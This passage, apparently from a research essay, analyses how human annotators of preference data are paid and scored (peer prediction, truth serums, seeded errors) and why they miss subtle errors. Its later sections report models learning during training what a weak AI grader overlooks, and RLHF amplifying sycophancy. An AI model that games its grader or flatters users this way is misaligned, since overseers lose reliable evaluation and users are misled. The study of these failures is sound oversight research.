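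This protection would fail if the next person's chance of spotting the error were below about 15%. Choosing A would then score better, because a forecast of 30% would be too far from the truth. Miller and colleagues prove that honesty scores better for someone whose beliefs match the vendor's forecast, so their proof doesn't cover an annotator who knows that this error is much harder to find than usual.

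The vendor also needs to know these probabilities in advance, and collusion remains possible. If everyone always chose A, each person would score ln 0.95, or about −0.05, which is higher than the average of about −0.23 for honest reports in this example. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty typically isn't the highest-paying equilibrium under peer prediction, and look for ways to make it so.

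### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, replaces the vendor's records with predictions from the annotators themselves. Each annotator makes her own choice and also estimates what share of people will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{share who chose the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}$$

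Suppose 80% of annotators choose A and expect 5% of people to choose B, while the other 20% choose B and expect 30% to do so. The geometric mean of the predictions for B is $0.05^{0.8} \times 0.30^{0.2}$, or about 7.2%. The actual share is 20%, so choosing B scores ln(0.20/0.072), or about 1.03. For A, the mean prediction is about 89% and the actual share is 80%, so choosing A scores about −0.11.

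The full method also scores the predictions. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) gives a version in which everyone's scores add up to zero. In the example, each annotator who found the error would score about 1.00, and each who missed it about −0.25. The truth serum thus rewards the person whom ordinary agreement scoring penalizes, without requiring the majority to recognize its error.

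This works because the annotators who chose A were surprised that anyone preferred B. If they had expected 25% to choose B, perhaps because some people like plain answers, B's score would be about −0.26 and A's about 0.08. The truth serum scores a vote for B the same way whether the annotator found an error or liked B's style, so a common taste for plain answers can hide the signal from annotators who found an error.

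Preference pairs also have too few labels for Prelec's method, which relies on large numbers of responses. NVIDIA's datasets had three to five labels per pair. If one of five annotators carelessly clicks on B while the other four choose A, her click alone makes B's share 20%. If all five had predicted a 5% share for B, she would score ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers have since designed versions for small groups, but annotators still have to make predictions as well as choices.

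### Comparing agreement across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a payment rule that uses only annotators' choices. An annotator earns credit for matching a peer on a task they both did, and loses credit according to how often their answers match on tasks they did separately. If everyone always gives the same answer, they match equally often in both cases and earn nothing. The method is meant to encourage effort as well as honesty, because an annotator can match a peer more often on shared tasks than on separate ones only if her answers depend on the task's content.

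For preference pairs, the result depends on how the vendor records the choices. Suppose it shows the two answers in random order and records the choice as "answer 1" or "answer 2". Annotators who choose by length then match on all shared pairs and half of unrelated ones, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Careful annotators who are right 80% of the time score 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. If the vendor instead records whether each annotator chose the longer or the shorter answer, those who choose by length match on all pairs, shared or unrelated, and score 1 − 1 = 0. But the vendor would have to think of each cue in advance, and some cues, such as fluency, are harder to measure than length.

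The second way of recording choices could also protect the annotator who found the error in A, if A is the longer answer. A peer matches her choice of B with probability 0.2. If annotators choose the shorter answer on 10% of pairs overall, she gains 0.1 on average (0.2 − 0.1). If they choose it on 30%, she loses 0.1 and would have done better by choosing A. With choices recorded as "answer 1" or "answer 2", she would lose 0.3. Faltings and colleagues note that the method needs workers who are right more than half the time, and only one in five workers is right on this pair.

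Faltings and colleagues propose a different adjustment, the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer. The payment for a match is proportional to 1 divided by the share of earlier answers that were the same as hers. If shorter answers usually get a share R of the votes, choosing B is worth 0.2/R and choosing A is worth 0.8/(1 − R). B is worth more if R is below 20%, the same condition as before. Both methods reward an answer that is more popular on this pair than on others, so neither helps if a shorter answer usually gets 30% of the votes and this one gets 20%.

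### A payment designed for comparisons

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, developed a payment for comparisons of the kind used in RLHF. It requires a third answer to the same prompt, C. One annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with A, and a third compares C with B. If the first annotator is right that B is better than A, then C should beat A more often than it beats B. Her payment is

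$$s_1 s_2 - s_1 s_3$$

where $s_1$ is 1 if she chooses B over A, $s_2$ is 1 if the second annotator chooses C over A, and $s_3$ is 1 if the third chooses C over B. Each is −1 otherwise. If she chooses B, she therefore earns 2 when C beats A but loses to B, loses 2 when C loses to A but beats B, and gets nothing in the other cases. If she chooses A, the gains and losses are reversed. Adding a constant can keep the payment from going below zero.

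Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this payment, given their assumptions about how preferences work. They also prove that honesty pays at least as well as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. If everyone clicks at random or always gives the same report, the expected payment is zero.

This doesn't protect the annotator who found the error in A. Four in five of her peers prefer A to B, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts A ahead by ln 4. Suppose C lies halfway between the two. Then C beats A one time in three and beats B two times in three. If she honestly chooses B, her expected payment is

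$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\right) = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

If she chooses A, it is +2/3. She is paid by comparison with people who judged different pairs, but most of them also missed the error and think A is a strong answer.

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the annotator knows less than she does. In the model, an annotator knows nothing about the two answers before judging them, and her own preference is her only clue to what others will prefer. If she prefers B, she should conclude that others probably do too. That is reasonable on average across all pairs. But an annotator who has found a subtle error knows that most people will probably miss it, and the model doesn't account for that knowledge. It also can't represent a majority that is wrong, because it defines the stronger answer as the one most people would prefer.

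Choosing by length can also pay more than judging honestly here, because length ranks any three answers without contradictions and the payment rewards consistent rankings. The average payment is about 0.67 if everyone chooses by length, but about 0.24 if everyone judges honestly and gets each comparison right 80% of the time. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only strategies that depend on an annotator's own preference between the two answers.

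The payment could favor the honest annotator if C exposed the error. For example, C might be a copy of A with the mistake corrected, so that anyone comparing the two would notice the difference. If C beat A 90% of the time and B 80% of the time, she would earn 0.2 on average for choosing B. But someone would have to find the error before writing C.

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on rankings of 10 kinds of sushi by 249 people in Japan. They chose a fairly uniform group, women aged 30 to 49, to limit contradictions between rankings. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount from their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. But nobody was working for the payment, and a preference for tuna over squid can't be factually wrong. The test therefore supports the mathematics for shared tastes, but provides little evidence about errors that most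 people miss.

### What agreement bonuses did to accuracy

The best experimental evidence against the claim that scoring by agreement rewards conformity comes from *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011). It compared fourteen incentive schemes for online workers answering questions about a website's content. The Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with the majority improved accuracy most. If paying for agreement made people abandon their own judgment, the penalty should have made answers less accurate. According to Faltings and colleagues, Shaw, Horton and Chen concluded that thinking about how others would respond led people to work more objectively.

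The task resembled the ordinary pairs in the example more than the pair with the hidden error. Anyone could check the answers by looking carefully at the website, so a worker who wanted to match the majority had good reason to look. The bonus was only 3 cents, so the result can't show what people would do if their jobs were at stake. The instructions, rather than the money, may have produced much of the effect.

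In another experiment that Faltings and colleagues describe, Huang and Fu asked people to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching a gold answer. But Faltings and colleagues point out that in these earlier studies, no answer was much more likely than the others. A worker who wanted to match her peers therefore had no obvious answer to guess.

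They therefore gave some workers such a guess. Workers on Mechanical Turk counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The true number was 34. Some workers were told that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average, some were told 34, and some were told nothing. They ran each version with two batches of 50 tasks and paid workers either a flat 5 cents or 1 cent plus a possible bonus. The table shows how far the average count was from the true number.

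| Bonus | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 4 cents for a "reasonable" count | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 4 cents for being within 1 of another worker's count | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Peer truth serum | Not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

Workers who saw the misleading hint and wanted to match each other had a reason to report an answer near 60. Yet the average error was smaller with the agreement bonus (3.3) than without it (5.6). The difference could easily be due to chance, but I see no sign that paying for agreement made the shared bias worse.

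The peer truth serum had an even lower error. It paid 1 cent for a match near the current average and 6 cents for a match anywhere else, which gave workers a reason to doubt the hint. Its error of 0.8 was clearly smaller than the 5.6 with no bonus, but its advantage over the simple agreement bonus was not quite statistically significant.

When the researchers repeated the no-bonus version with a flat payment of 1 cent instead of 5, the error with the misleading hint halved from 5.6 to 2.8, so some of the other differences are probably noise. Using the peer truth serum also required knowing which way the workers were biased. The researchers knew because they had planted the hint, but a vendor usually doesn't know which errors its annotators are missing.

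### Coordination when the game repeats

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) found much more conformity. Nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk played a Halloween game in which a house gives each player either M&M's or gummy bears, and the mix varies from house to house. Each player sees only her own candy and tells a clown which kind she received. The clown can't check, so he pays her based on how her claim compares with the others'. People played in small groups for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of one another's earlier claims.

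In the first version, a player earned $1.50 if she and another player both claimed M&M's, and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. If everyone had been honest, each player would have averaged 91 cents a round. By the end, all the players in about 46% of the games were claiming M&M's, whatever candy they had received. About 5% of the games had settled on honesty.

The second version paid $1.50 for matching on either candy, so neither was more profitable. In 36% of the games, players settled on gummy bears, which made up 55% of the candy. Players said afterwards that they had coordinated on gummy bears because they were slightly more common. A small difference that everyone knew about was enough for these groups to coordinate, and a visible difference in length might have the same effect on annotators.

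The researchers then tried two more complicated payment rules. One removed the equilibria in which everyone makes the same claim, and the other kept them but paid players very little for reaching them. Fewer players coordinated, but no game settled on honesty. When players instead received a constant 90 cents a round, two-thirds told the truth throughout.

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behavior. But their game made conformity easy, because players could lie without penalty, the instructions presented lying as acceptable, and players met the same few people every round. The players on constant pay also played alone, without seeing anyone else's claims, so the form of pay may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Annotators usually can't see each other's choices, and many would regard a knowingly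 wrong label as dishonest. But they work for months, and they can slowly learn from a weekly score which answers match.

The Faltings and Gao experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. In the Faltings experiment, a worker who counts devices once, for a few cents, has little chance to learn what others report, and counting is the obvious way to guess their answers. In the Gao experiment, players who repeat a game 20 times can find a rule that pays better than reporting the truth. Commercial labeling requires real reading, much as the Faltings task required real counting, but it also gives workers repeated feedback, as the Gao game did.

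### Whether the truth serum makes people more honest

Frank and colleagues asked about 3,850 people to flip a coin five times and report the results, with an extra cent for each head. Honest reports would be about 50% tails. People who were offered only this payment reported 43% tails. Others were told that an algorithm, the truth serum, would assess their honesty and that the top third would receive 50 cents. They reported 47% tails, which means the apparent lying fell by more than half.

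The threat of detection may explain much of this. In a similar experiment with dice, some participants could see the score for each possible answer, while others knew only that the truth serum was in use. Both groups were more honest than people without the truth serum, but seeing the scores made no significant difference. A warning might stop working if annotators came to see it as empty.

In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to replicate another positive result. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed people's answers to four of seven questions, which covered topics including free choice and the morality of torture. When the researchers put the seven questions to 706 people in Britain, the answers didn't differ significantly on any of them, although one difference narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.007006,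 against a limit of 0.007). They consider this a failed replication but note that their study could have missed small effects.

Participants in that study had little reason to lie about their opinions, so the truth serum may have had nothing to correct. It did worse in the device-counting experiment, where it produced larger errors than any other scheme, both without a hint and with the misleading one. With the truth serum, 28.5% of workers found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes. Asking annotators to predict their colleagues' choices on every pair would add work and probably confuse some of them, and researchers have not reliably found a benefit.

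### When agreement scores help

Agreement scores work well when most annotators will notice what a careful annotator notices. The scores can then identify people who click at random or ignore the question, and may also encourage annotators to set aside personal quirks. Shaw, Horton and Chen's result fits this case. The critics are right about a narrower set of pairs, where most people miss the flaw or many annotators already rely on the same cue. On those pairs, agreement can be high even if nobody examined the responses carefully.

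None of these experiments gave people two answers from a language model and paid them for matching others who had missed an error, so the size of the effect in commercial labeling is unknown. The arithmetic shows only that annotators have a reason to conform. That reason may be weak if subtle errors are rare or if annotators care more about being right than about 4 points of agreement.

A vendor worried about conformity may do better by having an expert check some labels than by adopting a more elaborate payment scheme. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown study a simple version of this in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*. With some probability, a trusted evaluator judges the same task, and the worker's reward depends on agreeing with the evaluator. Otherwise, the worker is rewarded regardless of what she reported. The paper shows that this gives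 stronger guarantees than a large set of peer-prediction methods while using the evaluator less.

Expert checks encourage honesty more when the vendor gives full credit for unchecked pairs, whatever the answer, than when it scores those pairs against peers. Suppose an expert who always finds the error in A checks a share c of the pairs, and the vendor scores the rest against the majority of three peers. An honest choice of B then matches with probability c + 0.104(1 − c), and a choice of A with probability 0.896(1 − c), so B is more likely to match only if the expert checks more than 44% of pairs. If the vendor instead gives full credit for every unchecked pair, B earns more credit on average at any rate of checking above zero, although a very low rate would give annotators little reason to spend 12 minutes looking for the error. Under either scheme, an expert who missed the error in A more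 than half the time would give annotators a reason to choose A.

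## Why errors that are hard to see go unreported

An annotator who would report any error she found may still decide not to look for one. Subtle errors are rare, so her first impression of a pair is usually right and checking seldom changes it. Suppose she initially prefers the worse answer in 2% of pairs, and would correct all of these mistakes if she spent 12 minutes on each pair instead of 4. Over 100 pairs, she would spend about 13 extra hours to correct two judgments. Even a vendor that knew which answer was better in every pair would see her accuracy rise only from 98% to 100%.

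Hourly pay doesn't solve this problem, because it pays annotators for the time they spend checking but gives them no extra reward for doing it. Scoring them against a perfect answer key doesn't solve it either, because two extra correct answers in 100 earn them very little. Better language models could make the problem worse, since annotators would have to read more good answers for each error they found.

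### The cost of paying for correct answers

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied this problem in 2025 for people who oversee AI systems. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI makes fewer mistakes, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. A company may choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or accept occasional failures, even when careful human checking would produce the best results.

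Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the argument to many more ways of paying people. In their model, an AI system suggests an answer to each task and is wrong with probability p. The annotator can submit the suggestion as it is or check it first. She chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e). If the suggestion is wrong, she notices and corrects it with probability q(e). Her answer is therefore correct with probability

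$$1 - p\,(1 - q(e))$$

Suppose the company pays R for each correct answer. Suppose also, as in the paper's simulations, that q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. The annotator's expected payoff is

$$R\,(1 - p + pe) - \frac{e^2}{2}$$

At effort e, a little more effort earns her Rp per unit and costs her e per unit, so she stops at e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, at which she catches half of the wrong suggestions, the company has to set R = 0.5/p. The table gives the result in dollars.

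| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Reward per correct task | Average pay per task | Errors corrected in 1,000 tasks | Pay per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | $2.25 | 100 | $22.50 |
| 2% | $25 | $24.75 | 10 | $2,475 |
| 0.2% | $250 | $249.75 | 1 | $249,750 |

The effort of checking costs the annotator the equivalent of only 12.5 cents per task. The company pays much more than that because it can't distinguish an answer she checked from one she simply accepted. When 2% of suggestions are wrong, it pays her $25 for each of the 98 in 100 that were already correct.

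Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that rises linearly with the number of correct answers must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. For all other payments based on accuracy, they derive a lower bound that grows with log(1/p) if the annotator cares only about her average pay. When the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, 1/p rises tenfold and log(1/p) rises only about 2.4-fold, but both grow without limit as errors become rarer. The second result is meant to cover gold questions, random spot checks and agreement with other annotators.

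The proof of the second result makes a strong assumption, that a single payment rule must keep people checking at every possible error rate. A company that knew the rate was 2% could instead pay about $41 for each batch of 50 tasks completed without a mistake. With the same formulas for effort and cost, the annotator would again choose an effort of 0.5, but the company would pay an average of about 50 cents per task instead of almost $25. But she would lose the bonus on about 40% of batches even if she worked exactly as hard as the company wanted, and someone would have to know the right answer to all 50 tasks.

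The model also excludes fines, because it assumes that payments cannot fall below zero. Fining the annotator $25 for each wrong answer would give her the same incentive to check as paying her $25 for each right one, and at an effort of 0.5 the fines would average only 25 cents per task. Few people would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing future work acts somewhat like a fine for mistakes that the vendor notices.

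Paying for agreement is worse than the theorem suggests. Suppose two annotators see the same wrong suggestion, and each corrects it half the time. The first annotator has a 50% chance of matching the second whether she corrects it or leaves it alone. She gains nothing by checking, so no agreement bonus, however large, would hold effort at 0.5. If the second annotator catches fewer than half of the errors, the first loses matches by correcting them, like the annotator who found the error in the polished answer. Yin and colleagues miss this because they model other annotators' answers as random and unrelated to whether this particular suggestion was wrong.

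### A bonus for catching seeded errors

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, a small share of tasks into which the company puts known errors, with a bonus for each one the annotator corrects. If the company seeds a share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b, extra effort earns the annotator ρb per unit, so with the same formulas she chooses e = ρb. Her effort no longer depends on the AI system's own error rate. With 5% of tasks seeded and a bonus of $10, her effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong on 20% of the other tasks or on 0.2%.

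In 1,000 tasks, she would meet 50 seeded errors and catch 25, so the company would pay $250 in bonuses, or 25 cents per task. Writing the errors would cost another $1,500, six times as much as the bonuses, if an expert who earns $60 an hour spent half an hour on each. The company could instead seed only 1% of tasks and pay $50 for each catch. She would put in the same effort and earn the same average bonus, and the company would need only 10 errors. However, more than a third of annotators who did 100 tasks would never meet a seeded error and would have to take the company's word that the bonus existed.

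At an effort of 0.5, the annotator also misses half of the AI's own mistakes. The company would need to double the bonus to $20 for her to catch them all, and it would then pay an average of $1 per task because she would also catch every seeded error.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on public data, including a survey about American politicians and measurements of proteins, to see how precisely it could estimate an average or another statistic on a fixed budget. Combined with choosing which items to label, the scheme cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the survey and about 70% less for the proteins. But the annotators were simulated, and they responded to the bonus as the formulas predicted. The scheme still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when simulated annotators responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the company expected, but how real annotators would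 respond is unknown. Also, a statistician who knows how often annotators miss errors can correct an average for them, whereas a reward model trains on each wrong label uncorrected.

#### Whether annotators can recognize the seeded tasks

An annotator who could recognize every seeded task would check only those. Partial recognition is less harmful. For example, if she believes an ordinary-looking task has a 4% chance of being seeded instead of 5%, a $10 bonus leads her to put in an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

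Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make the errors hard to recognize. A company can alter the AI's suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Or it can reuse the AI's real past mistakes that annotators corrected. These look natural, but because somebody had to notice each one, a collection of them will contain few of the subtle errors that annotators tend to miss. Gold questions rarely test subtle errors for much the same reason.

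OpenAI has shown that people can write convincing errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors were asked to check that a language model reviewing the code missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the researchers and the model. Small models that OpenAI trained to recognize edited code struggled, though larger ones did better. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than those that annotators had caught in ordinary work, and the researchers say the inserted bugs differed considerably from the mistakes language models make naturally.

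Yin and colleagues argue that seeded errors don't need to look perfectly natural if finding them takes the same careful reading as finding real ones. Their argument seems right for proofreading, where a person who reads every sentence will come across every kind of typo. It is less convincing for factual claims. If most seeded errors are wrong dates, an annotator will learn to look up dates but may still accept an invented quotation. She can learn this from her bonuses, because each one shows that a task was seeded. A vendor could delay the bonuses and pay them as a lump sum, but then annotators would find it harder to see that checking earns them money.

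### From AI suggestions to preference labels

All of this theory concerns people who check suggestions from an AI system, so applying it to a choice between two answers is an inference. The annotator usually sees no suggested choice. Her first impression therefore takes the place of the AI's suggestion, and p becomes the chance that this impression is wrong.

The inference seems reasonable because both jobs involve deciding whether to spend time on something that is probably fine. Some evidence suggests that people respond as the theory predicts. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. An annotator may react the same way to an answer that reads well.

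Annotators may even have less reason to check facts when labeling preferences than people have when reviewing AI suggestions, because many errors don't change which answer is better. In the example about Euro 2024, an annotator who finds the wrong date still chooses the answer that names Spain. If one pair in ten contains a subtle error but only one such error in five reverses the choice, p is 2%, not 10%. On the other 8% of pairs, finding the error wouldn't change the choice the reviewer sees, though it might improve the annotator's written explanation.

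The theory also assumes that the annotator knows the error rate, but in practice she acts on what she believes it to be. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's ability affect where they put their effort. In the worked example with a $25 reward, an annotator would choose an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5 if she believed that 1% of suggestions were wrong when the true figure was 2%.

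If a vendor seeded errors in preference pairs and paid a bonus for choosing the better answer, it would often reward luck, because an annotator who flips a coin is right half the time. The vendor could instead pay annotators for naming the error, though it would then have to filter out false reports.

An alternative to seeding errors is to make errors easier to locate. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Suppose the overall error rate is 2%, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks and annotators know which tenth. The error rate in those tasks is 20%, so a reward of $2.50 is enough to hold effort at 0.5 on them. A lab could apply this to preference labels by marking the claims in each answer to which its model assigns the lowest confidence, but errors made with high confidence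 would then get even less attention.

### Errors that paid annotators missed

Several projects have found that paid annotators missed errors or relied on shortcuts. None compared different forms of pay, so they can't show that pay or scoring was the cause.

The earliest case is OpenAI's 2019 project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Annotators liked summaries that copied whole sentences from the original text, and the model learned to copy. The researchers suspected that annotators were relying on simple heuristics. Copied sentences are quick to approve, so time pressure could have contributed. But OpenAI had asked the annotators to pay attention to accuracy, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The annotators may just have been following their instructions.

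A confident tone can hide factual errors. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in a cautious or an assertive style. Workers on Prolific marked which answers contained errors, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The workers reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' normal style, but the researchers found fewer.

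In over 97% of attention checks, these workers gave a lower rating to an answer that belonged to a different question, so they were not clicking at random. But anyone who reads the first line can pass such a check, while finding a factual error may require a search. The workers also agreed much less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals to answer (0.94), which are easy to spot. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgment of each type of error. That could happen under any form of pay. They suggest using trained annotators with suitable incentives, or combining several people's judgments carefully.

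Annotators also missed errors in OpenAI's own training data. McAleese and colleagues ran a language model called CriticGPT on a large share of the ChatGPT answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second annotator rated "flawless" answers without CriticGPT's help, the new rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

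The two percentages can't be compared directly because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized, which should contain more errors than the rest. A persuasive but mistaken criticism could also have misled some reviewers. Still, the 6% probably underestimates missed errors, because the second annotator could easily miss what the first had missed.

McAleese and colleagues studied why contractors missed bugs in code. The contractors came from the pool that trained ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review but caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the language models did. The researchers attribute most of the gap to three causes, in this order: the contractors wrote shorter reviews, they lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries, and some bugs were hard to find. Pay could affect the length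 of a review, since each further comment takes time, but it couldn't give a contractor knowledge of an unfamiliar library without many more hours of paid study.

Those results are from 2024 or earlier, and both the models and the annotators have changed since. Newer re-checks are less direct. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain some of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to object in 91% of these cases. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, but when shown the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

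Vendors often require a written explanation as proof that the annotator thought about her choice, but this experiment suggests that such proof is weak. Participants were paid regardless of what they wrote, so neither a piece rate nor an agreement score gave them a reason to accept the swap. They may have trusted the website. Some may have noticed the swap but preferred not to object, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps when all their responses were considered.

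*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored answers from AI systems, where the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search kept only differences of at least 15 points, so these cases can't show how common such inconsistencies are. They could reflect inattention, a change of mind or a comparison with different neighboring answers.

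Researchers increasingly use models to search for bad labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to flag suspicious pairs in open datasets. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but a reward model trained on people's labels may miss the same errors they do. Errors in machine-made ratings can also go unnoticed. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset put the wrong answer first in nearly half of all examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data months after its release.

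### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A reward model can still learn the right preference when a fair number of labels are wrong at random. Suppose 90% of careful people prefer answer B to answer A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives B a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then flipped at random, B's share falls to 74% and its lead to about 1.0. B still wins, and more labels make that clearer. But if 80% of annotators miss the same error in A and choose it, A leads by about 1.4, and more labels only reinforce the wrong result.

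Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how much random mistakes matter. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted a chosen share of them, and trained a smaller language model on the result. They counted how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding 10 percentage points of noise reduced this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, training helped slightly.

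The experiments used three kinds of random noise, including one that made mistakes more likely on close pairs, and all three did similar harm. None made annotators repeatedly favor the same type of bad answer, so the results can't show how shared mistakes would affect training.

A low overall error rate can also obscure shared mistakes. If 5% of pairs contain a decisive subtle error and 80% of annotators miss it, only 4% of all labels are wrong because of it, far below the 20% to 40% that Gao and colleagues report for preference data in general. If the other labels were all correct, an audit would show 96% accuracy, even though four in five labels on the pairs with a subtle error would favor the wrong answer.

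Wu's experiments come closer to testing this. He trained reward models on about 160,000 public pairs after flipping some of the labels. The smaller of two reward models reversed its choice on about 20% of test pairs when 30% of the labels were flipped at random, and on 23% when he flipped the 30% with the clearest winners. When he flipped the 30% of pairs that a reward model scored as closest, the same model reversed its choice on 40%, about twice as many as with random flipping. Pairs with a subtle error may often be close calls, but real annotators wouldn't get every close call wrong, so this experiment is only a rough stand-in for shared human mistakes.

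Random noise did harm in these experiments too. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most companies to notice. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose with the noise, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

Training the language model can then magnify a shared mistake. Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026) analyze this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for answers that agree with the user's opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* summarizes their result as follows. Whether training makes the model agree more or less depends on whether, among the answers it already gives, those that agree with the user tend to earn higher rewards. If they do, the model comes to agree more. The same reasoning should apply to a confident tone that hides errors.

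AI graders provide some evidence of this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak AI grader rewarded models during training on medical questions, and a panel of stronger graders checked its judgments. At first, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points, evidently because the models had learned what the weak grader would overlook.

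Some shared mistakes give a model nothing to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews research on training with automatically checked answers, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when the model can't turn them into a reward. In one case, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the model's training reward, but its accuracy on new problems didn't change, and the number of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps.

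The effect of flawed preference labels on training therefore depends largely on what makes the flawed answer attractive. Training can make a model more assertive, because an assertive tone wins votes and is easy for a language model to produce. It doesn't encourage wrong dates that nobody checks, because they don't win votes. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence, since the two models also differed in other ways.

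## How laboratory rater studies pay, and what they leave out

Much of the evidence that people miss errors in model answers comes from laboratory studies, but their participants often work on different terms from commercial annotators. Those terms vary across ten studies published between 2022 and 2026. Seven are well-known tests of how well people judge difficult answers, and three are more recent.

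Three of the well-known studies paid by the hour. In one of them, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) hired ten people through Surge AI, the vendor that runs DataAnnotation, to answer hard multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Surge paid at least $20 an hour, with nothing extra for correct answers. With the chatbot's help, participants did better than they or the chatbot did alone.

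In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), two people who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between them. Judges earned the same hourly wage however well they did, but a leaderboard ranked them. They chose correctly 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

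In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models as the debaters. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, the labeling company that recommends paying experts per task, but paid them $35 an hour. Judges who read debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

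Other researchers tied pay to each judgment. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. The workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers about a story of about 5,000 words, and reading an argument for each answer didn't help them. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelancers also read counterarguments, which didn't help either. Their bonus for each question depended on correctness and confidence, and could be negative.

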